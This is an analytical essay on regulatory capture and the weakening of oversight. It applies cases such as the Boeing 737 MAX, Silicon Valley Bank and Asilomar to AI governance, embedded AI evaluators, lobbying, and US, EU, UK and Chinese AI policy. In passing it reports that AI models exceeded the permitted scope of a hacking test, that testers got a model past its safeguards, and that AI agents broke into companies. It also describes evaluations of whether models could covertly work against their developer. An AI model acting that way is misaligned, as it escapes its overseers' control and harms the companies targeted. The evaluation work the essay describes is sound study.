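Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to favor the interests of the industry it regulates over the public's. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Governments can offer companies subsidies, fixed prices and protection from new competitors. Each company gains a lot from these favors while each member of the public loses only a little, so companies have more reason to organize. They can also offer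 politicians votes and money in return.

Stigler's theory fits a licensing rule that only the largest AI companies could afford to follow. It fits less well when companies want fewer rules. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, distinguishes "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that apply to it.

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that regulators become captured as they age. He described a cycle that begins when a long campaign for reform produces a new agency, which is zealous but inexperienced, while the companies it regulates are well prepared. Then the public loses interest, the agency deals mostly with those companies, and it learns to avoid conflict. In old age it protects the status quo until a scandal brings reform. Most AI overseers are young,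 but few have the legal mandate that Bernstein's agencies started with, so they need the companies' goodwill from the beginning.

Carpenter and Moss think people are too quick to call regulators captured, often because they dislike a decision. To prove capture, they say, a critic must first explain what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute. The critic must then show that policy shifted from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of it. A captured regulator may still do more good than harm, which they call weak capture. By their standard, an overseer can depend heavily on a company without being captured.

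### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane in 2017, but Boeing employees had done much of the work on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in this delegation program, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and eventually 79 of 91. The employees who represented the FAA depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. According to the House transportation committee's September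 2020 report, 39% of those who answered a company survey in 2016 perceived undue pressure.

Boeing was in a hurry because its rival Airbus had announced a more efficient version of its A320. Instead of designing a new plane, Boeing put larger engines on the 737 and added MCAS to compensate for their effect on handling. It also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed that training. In 2013, Boeing staff noted that if they presented MCAS as a new function, there might be a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee representing the FAA agreed.

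MCAS originally worked only in rare high-speed maneuvers and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and a single sensor could now trigger it. The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents that explained the change. In March 2016, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

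In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the outcome as "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The House investigators found that four of the Boeing employees representing the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own engineers. At least six FAA specialists objected that debris from a broken engine could cut the 737 MAX's rudder cables, but managers accepted Boeing's argument that a redesign was impractical. The cables played no part in the MAX's two fatal crashes. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked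 on the software. The second crash came three months after the analysis.

The case for capture is stronger here than in most examples. Boeing deliberately limited what the FAA knew, and in 2021 it admitted that two of its employees had deceived the agency about MCAS. Manufacturers had also lobbied for more delegation. But Congress voted openly to expand delegation in 2012 and 2018, partly because it wanted faster certification, so Boeing was not solely responsible for the FAA's deference. Oversight also lagged, because FAA engineers were relying on an assessment of a weaker version of MCAS.

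In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act still allows manufacturers' employees to act on the FAA's behalf, but it requires the FAA to approve each of them and forbids manufacturers to interfere with them. It also requires companies to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

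There were good reasons to keep delegating certification work. The FAA and its predecessors had done so for decades while flying became much safer. Between February 2009 and the Lion Air crash, accidents on large US airlines killed one passenger. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In 2020, an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded that the system was sound overall. Better engines, training and air traffic control also made flying safer, so the record doesn't prove that delegation helped, only that it can coexist with very high safety, at least when the regulator understands the technology and has decades of accident investigations to learn from.

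### The Minerals Management Service

The US Minerals Management Service had conflicting duties. It leased offshore tracts to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year from them, but it also enforced the safety rules they had to follow. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in US history. The presidential commission on the disaster found that the agency had put revenue ahead of safety and that its staff lacked the training and resources to oversee deepwater drilling. The agency also relied heavily on technical standards written by the oil industry's trade association. Inspectors in one Louisiana office had accepted gifts from companies, but those gifts did not cause the agency's other weaknesses.

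The government split the agency's work among three new bodies, with separate ones for revenue and safety. In Carpenter and Moss's book, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan disputes the common view that the industry had captured the agency. He argues that it put production first largely because Congress and successive presidents wanted cheap domestic energy and revenue. If he is right, separating revenue from safety makes the conflict between them more visible but does not remove the political pressure behind it.

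### Governments that test by invitation

Government AI testers depend on companies mainly for access to models. In 2024, the US institute announced voluntary agreements to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. That autumn, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes were then known, tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological, hacking and software skills and for the strength of its safeguards. They got the model to answer requests it should have refused.

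A company can learn things from these tests that it didn't know. In August 2026 the British institute told OpenAI that its models and another developer's had gone beyond the permitted scope of a hacking test. But the testing is voluntary, so a company that doesn't want such news could stop offering its models. Governments can also change the institutes' purpose, as the US did in 2025.

The institutes have less trouble finding expertise than the oil regulator did, partly because they recruit from the companies and the small research groups around them. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI, founded the research center from which METR grew, led safety work at the US institute and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Nothing about his career suggests favoritism, and few people could do all those jobs. But when the companies and their overseers draw on the same small group of people,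 they are likely to share blind spots.

### The terms for embedded evaluators

Outside testers had much less freedom before companies let embedded evaluators work alongside their staff. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that testers needed its approval to publish results from testing before a model's release, and that it had the final say over what its own reports included.

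In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. That fear is reasonable, but outsiders may need the same information to judge a model's risk.

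Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that under Anthropic's October arrangement with METR, company staff may speak to the six embedded evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Anthropic says evaluators need financial and operational independence from it, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they may not own Anthropic shares. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

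The four assessors that OpenAI announced in November have narrower assignments. The table compares their main terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Subject | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR may dispute publicly |
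| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months, with OpenAI approving staff contacts | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
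| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models and staff | No public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, studied through models' internal workings | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | Findings go first to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

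If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. This could discourage the employees whose concerns Apollo most needs to hear from coming forward. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also approves individual members of some of the assessors' teams.

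### Who pays

METR accepts no money from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations, with some government funding. It received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could keep operating if any one company stopped cooperating. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies for its evaluations, research and engineering, so it partly depends on them for its working tools. Replacing those credits could be expensive.

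Other evaluators have closer commercial links to the industry. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an approach Goodfire turned down. A firm that might sell itself or its services to a developer has a reason to be agreeable, though its value also depends partly on its reputation for honesty.

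### Lobbying and political support

Companies can also affect oversight by influencing the politicians who decide how strong it should be. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems politicians discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten were worried about the industry's influence on academic research, and nine about its control of information. The experts mostly feared that the result would be weak regulation or none. The interviews record the kinds of influence that informed people noticed, so they can't show how often that influence changed a law.

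The companies' lobbying has grown quickly since then. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent roughly $3 million in 2025. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who oppose strict state rules for AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stronger safeguards.

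Carpenter and Moss's standard is useful because AI companies are spending money on both sides. Lobbying figures alone can't show that policy moved against the public interest, or that the companies caused the shift. But politicians who depend on either side's money may hesitate to create an overseer that companies on both sides would dislike.

### Does embedding reduce dependence or deepen it?

The argument for embedding evaluators in a company is that they don't have to rely on the company's own account. For its separate November study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR spent about 11 weeks analyzing internal data and interviewed staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An outsider with access only to a public model could not have done that. Close access also hasn't stopped METR from criticizing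 Anthropic. It found the company's February argument about automated research inadequate. An evaluator who works in the building can ask follow-up questions the same day and may hear about problems that nobody thought to include in a report.

The drawback of inside access is that the company can end it, and everyone involved knows this. The more an evaluator's work depends on that access, the more it stands to lose by offending the company. METR and Redwood Research said that OpenAI's feedback on their Hugging Face report led them to change its structure, emphasis and tone, but that no other information important to their conclusions was removed. They also acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

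Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Even with that legal protection, examiners can become too deferential. In a 2009 review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision before the financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim quoted one employee: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

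Embedded evaluators rely less on a company's summaries but more on its permission. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is probably a net improvement, because METR has its own money, can study the company's practices and is allowed to dispute redactions publicly. OpenAI's arrangement is less clearly an improvement, because the assignments are short and the company controls more of the assessors' contact with staff. The assessors can still find technical faults that nobody else would see. Both companies will face a harder test when an evaluator publishes something that delays a profitable release and then asks for access to the next model.

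### Making auditors harder to influence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that would reduce reliance on each company's goodwill. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between jobs at auditors and AI companies. Standard contract terms would prevent a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The paper also proposes exploring ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

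They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, their near-term goal for leading developers, requires more access and covers the whole company, including internal deployment. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the researchers say the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, which would help with lag.

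A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modeled on the US board that has supervised public companies' auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more work if audits became standard. But these contributors are also among the few people who know what current audits miss, and their proposals would put their employers under stricter supervision.

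## How governments delay, narrow and restore oversight

A body that accredits AI auditors and punishes bad ones would need legal powers, which only governments can grant. Governments often grant such powers after a shock and can weaken them once people stop paying attention.

### Why attention fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public concern about a problem rises and falls, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people expect a quick solution. They gradually learn how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. People become discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another problem. But the agencies and programs that governments set up during the alarm usually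 survive.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it, a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and it was not exciting. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions, at least until a catastrophe. It doesn't fit the third well, because AI agents that break into companies make dramatic news. Public attention may therefore return to AI more often than to a duller problem such as traffic congestion.

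*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested for this cycle in 2,071 changes to US federal organizations between 1933 and 1982. In most policy areas, activity peaked in one decade and then fell. Where Peters and Hogwood could compare the periods before and after a peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. The government also replaced organizations more often than it abolished them without a successor. However, the study counted organizational changes and did not measure power, so a new agency with a weaker mission would still count as a replacement.

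Public attention matters because, as Stigler argued, companies have more reason to organize than the public does. Suppose a rule would cost each of five AI companies $100 million a year and be worth $10 a year to each of 300 million people. The total benefit, $3 billion, is six times the cost. But each company has good reason to spend millions fighting the rule, and hardly anyone would spend an afternoon defending $10. After a disaster, voters may care enough to outweigh the companies, but a few years later politicians hear mostly from the companies.

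International rivalry makes restraint even harder. A country that slows its own AI companies bears most of the losses itself, while the whole world shares the benefit of lower risk. Politicians can also point to a shrinking lead over China, but not to an accident that a rule prevented.

### How the United States eased its bank rules

US bank supervision tightened, eased and then failed. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion, though the Fed could still apply the standards to banks above $100 billion. A 2019 Fed rule then lightened the requirements for many of the banks in between.

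Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It took large, mostly uninsured deposits from technology companies and their investors and put much of the money into long-term securities. Those securities lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew over $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed it.

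The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, blamed the bank's directors and managers but also criticized the Fed. Higher thresholds for closer supervision had delayed it by at least three years. Between 2017 and 2020, the hours scheduled for supervising the bank fell by over 40%, partly because of the pandemic, even as the bank grew rapidly. Fed staff told the reviewers they felt pressure to meet a higher burden of proof before criticizing a bank, although no formal policy required it. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement to make the bank fix its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it. By then it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks.

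Oversight of the bank was delayed as well as weakened. The bank had grown large enough to face stricter rules, but some of them did not yet apply because of long transition periods. The Fed would have first stress-tested it in 2024, rather than in 2020 as under the old rules. Supervisors were also slower to downgrade the bank because it had earned good ratings when it was smaller.

It is less clear whether the old rules would have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve estimated that they would have required it to hold about $14 billion more in easily sold assets in February 2023, only a tenth of what depositors withdrew or were about to withdraw. The old rules would also have made the bank count losses on some of its securities, which would have lowered its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the required 7%. The stronger argument for the old rules is that earlier stress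 tests and public disclosures might have pushed managers to change course in time. The Fed acknowledged that it is hard to separate the causes of a single failure, and that under the old rules the bank might have limited its foreign business to avoid the strictest requirements.

### The dispute over Silicon Valley Bank

Critics challenged Barr's conclusion from the start. The American Action Forum, a think tank, called the 2018 easing "essentially neutral" for the bank. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the material the Fed released was "selective and incomplete". The law firm Davis Polk (2023) pointed out that the Fed's inspector general had found different root causes, such as supervisors' failure to focus on the bank's most important risks.

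Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, hired an outside firm, Starling, for a new review. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) describes its preliminary findings, which Bowman announced in September. The review found that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's serious weaknesses by March 2022. They delayed acting partly because of a longstanding "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and partly because it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Bowman said neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, who held the post before Barr, caused the delays.

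In a June letter, senators on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had already called the review a "partisan sham", citing Quarles's connection to Starling and Bowman's own vote for the easing. The Fed has not released the full report. According to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026), the preliminary findings assess three earlier government reviews and leave new insights for later.

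Both sides had a stake in the explanation. Barr's review relied partly on interviews with supervisors, who had a reason to blame policy for their own hesitation, and Bowman had supported that policy. But both reviews found that supervisors saw danger and waited for more proof. If that caution was already part of the Fed's culture before 2018, the easing did not create it but may have made it worse. Either way, supervisors could fail to use powers they still had.

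### The first round of US AI policy

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 started the alarm stage for AI. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The government also set up the US AI Safety Institute.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. A new order three days later described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. The revocation was a clear case of erosion, because it ended the federal reporting requirement without a replacement. The timing fits Downs's cycle, but the election of a president with different views would explain it more simply.

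In June 2025 the administration renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. The center's new mission included protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules, but it kept testing models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and it later found the two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. As Peters and Hogwood would expect, the government replaced the institute instead of abolishing it.

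### What survived in the state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large AI models to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut the models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it targeted models for their size and cost regardless of how people used them. He warned that it could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

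Newsom's criticism of fixed thresholds was reasonable, but SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also uses one. The more important difference is that SB 53 relies on disclosure and does not prohibit dangerous releases.

New York's RAISE Act lost a similar provision. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments removed the prohibition, reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and created an office to oversee developers.

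Neither state had a comparable law before, so both laws strengthened oversight. But legislators mainly granted the power to see, one of the three powers that overseers need, and removed the provisions that would have let a state stop a release. Anthropic's revisions of its safety policy similarly added disclosures and loosened rules that could have delayed a model's release.

### Federal attempts to override the states

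In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not easily comply with 50 different sets of rules and that the burden would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill and failed.

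Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts. In March 2026, it asked Congress to override burdensome state laws but leave some others in place, such as those that protect children.

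Different rules in different states burden developers, and one good federal law would be simpler. But a federal law that overrides state laws without setting comparable requirements would weaken oversight of developers. California, New York and Illinois still had their laws in December 2026, so the threat of lawsuits had not ended state regulation, though it may have discouraged some stricter bills.

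### The White House in fall 2026

Federal policy began to change again after AI agents broke into several companies' systems. Trump called September's accord with six technology companies "morally binding", but that month he also called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).

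In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed to be managed carefully but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

The task force and the accord show that the government is paying more attention, but neither replaces the reporting requirement that Trump revoked in 2025. The accord is a moral obligation, so it depends on each company's willingness to keep its word when doing so becomes expensive. The task force could still lead to stronger rules, since people who want them can take their evidence to an official body.

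### Europe, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in phases. Its first bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. Rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect the same month.

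The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. That is a good reason for some delay, because companies would otherwise have had to guess what the law required. But if METR's trend holds, the length of the software tasks AI can complete will grow about 22-fold in the 16 months between the old start date and the new one. Software that screens job applicants won't become 22 times as risky, but regulators may have to supervise very different products from the ones they prepared for.

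The amendment weakened oversight by postponing some duties, but not those for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI. It also strengthened oversight by banning apps that create fake nude images of people. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the institute's scope but kept its work on dangerous capabilities. In its 2024 manifesto, the governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government put off its planned bill in 2025.

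Since 2023, China has required companies to assess the security of many public chatbots and register them, largely to control what the chatbots tell people. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites or apps. The commerce ministry said one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). These controls give the government more say over where models go, but they do not check how safely companies develop them at home.

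The table shows the main measures and their status in December 2026.

| Measure | Change | Stated reason | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | Removed, January 2025 | Barrier to innovation | Not in force |
| US AI Safety Institute | Narrowed and renamed, June 2025 | Safety had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation | Tests models under voluntary agreements |
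| California SB 1047 | Blocked by veto, September 2024 | Targeted size, not actual use | Never became law |
| California SB 53 | Added, September 2025 | Protect the public while the industry grows | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Added, but narrowed by amendments | Consistency with California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | Proposed, then rejected, July 2025 | Avoid 50 sets of rules | Not in force |
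| EU duties for general-purpose models | Added in phases | Manage risks from widely used models | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU high-risk rules | Delayed, July 2026 | Technical standards not ready | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Added, July 2026 | Protect people from fake sexual images | In force since December 2 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Narrowed and renamed, February 2025 | Focus on security and crime | Tests models under voluntary agreements |
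| China's AI export controls | Proposed, October 2026 | Prevent misuse, among other aims | Draft, with advance registration of exports |

### What experts expect from governance failure

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks, including governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

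The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments added no new safeguards. Saeri and colleagues report 14–17% for governance failure and competition between developers. Competition was at 16.6%, which puts governance failure at about 14%. The estimate for governance failure fell to between 5% and 10% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

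The experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to two groups: governments, regulators and standards bodies, and the developers of general-purpose models. Saeri and colleagues warn that both groups could weaken together, because developers under competitive pressure may press governments for looser rules. One expert cited CAISI as an example of how a change in the political climate can alter a government institute's priorities.

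These percentages are better evidence of how worried the participants were than of what will happen. The participants were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts, and they had no record of accurate forecasting. They may also have imagined different precautions. Governance failure usually does harm by failing to prevent another danger, such as a cyberattack, so the 14% estimate for it overlaps with the estimates for those dangers and can't be added to them.

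### Public opinion and policy

Public concern about AI was high in the United States in fall 2026. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

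Federal policy has changed much less than these figures might suggest. One explanation is that people can think AI is moving too fast and still vote on prices or immigration. Pollsters also do not ask people to accept trade-offs, such as slower medical progress or a smaller lead over China, and support for strict rules might fall if they did. Public worry does not guarantee strict rules elsewhere either. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found that people in Europe were more nervous about AI than people in Asia, yet the EU postponed some of its main rules that summer.

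Public opinion probably has more influence when a decision is easy to follow. In an open vote on a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, only one senator voted to keep the ban. Voters are less likely to notice an amendment that removes a prohibition on release before a law takes effect, or a new start date for rules that few people have read. AI companies employ staff to track such changes.

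## How to tell weakening from justified change

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI because technical standards were not ready, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because pausing alone might leave careless developers in the lead. Supporters and critics can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether either change reflects learning or weakened oversight.

A fair judgment of a rule change depends on what people knew when they made it. The outcome alone doesn't settle whether the change was justified. After the loss of *Challenger*, NASA's acceptance of damaged O-rings looked like obvious drift, but at the time it came with tests and calculations and seemed to be based on growing experience. If nothing goes wrong, people can make the opposite mistake and conclude that the old rule was never needed.

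### How biologists restricted and then freed their own work

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in hamsters. Berg postponed that step after other scientists objected, but by 1973 a new enzyme had made it much easier to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms.

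In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange) or to DNA from other viruses.

Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes the meeting that followed in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. About 150 molecular biologists agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had joined Berg's call for a pause but now wanted to end it without such detailed restrictions.

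The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) explains that each type of experiment required a set level of physical containment (secure laboratories) and biological containment (organisms unlikely to survive outside them). The guidelines at first bound only researchers with NIH funding, but other federal agencies then adopted them and most companies chose to comply.

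Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, concedes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough infection experts, who knew how unlikely *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was to cause an epidemic. In June 1977 scientists reviewed the evidence at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that such an epidemic was not a serious danger.

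NIH scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin also led a direct test of the risk, in which researchers put DNA from a mouse tumor virus into K-12. In results published in 1979, mice that swallowed the living bacteria did not become infected, though some of the copied viral DNA could infect mice when researchers injected it. An opponent had sued to block the study, and a federal court ruled for the government in March 1978. Strict rules can restrict the experiments that would show whether the rules are necessary.

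*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how NIH then eased the guidelines in steps. The December 1978 revision exempted many experiments and lowered the containment required for others. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the rules for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of studies used, and let many researchers notify only a local safety committee. In July 1981 it exempted work with K-12 altogether. But when two prominent biologists proposed making the guidelines voluntary, NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

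### What the critics objected to

Many of the people judging the risk of recombinant DNA research wanted to do the research. Time's *Doomsday* reported that David Hogness, who was inserting fruit fly genes into bacteria, led the subcommittee that drafted the guidelines. The activist group Science for the People had told the Asilomar meeting that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop the research until NIH published a full study of its environmental effects. Other critics thought manipulating DNA upset the order of nature, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

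Public pressure changed who made the decisions. Before the 1978 revision, the federal health department held a public hearing and NIH reviewed 170 letters. The advisory committee then gained 14 members, six of them non-biologists. From then on, NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in an open meeting. These reforms did not resolve the ethical objection, which experiments on mice could not settle either.

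The case for easing the rules was strong. NIH had evidence that other scientists could check, and it relaxed the rules most for the strain they knew best. A critic might still see some signs of drift. The 1981 exemption began with a letter from representatives of the local safety committees, which belonged to the institutions doing the research. NIH had also eased the rules five months after the Supreme Court ruled in June 1980 that inventors could patent engineered organisms.

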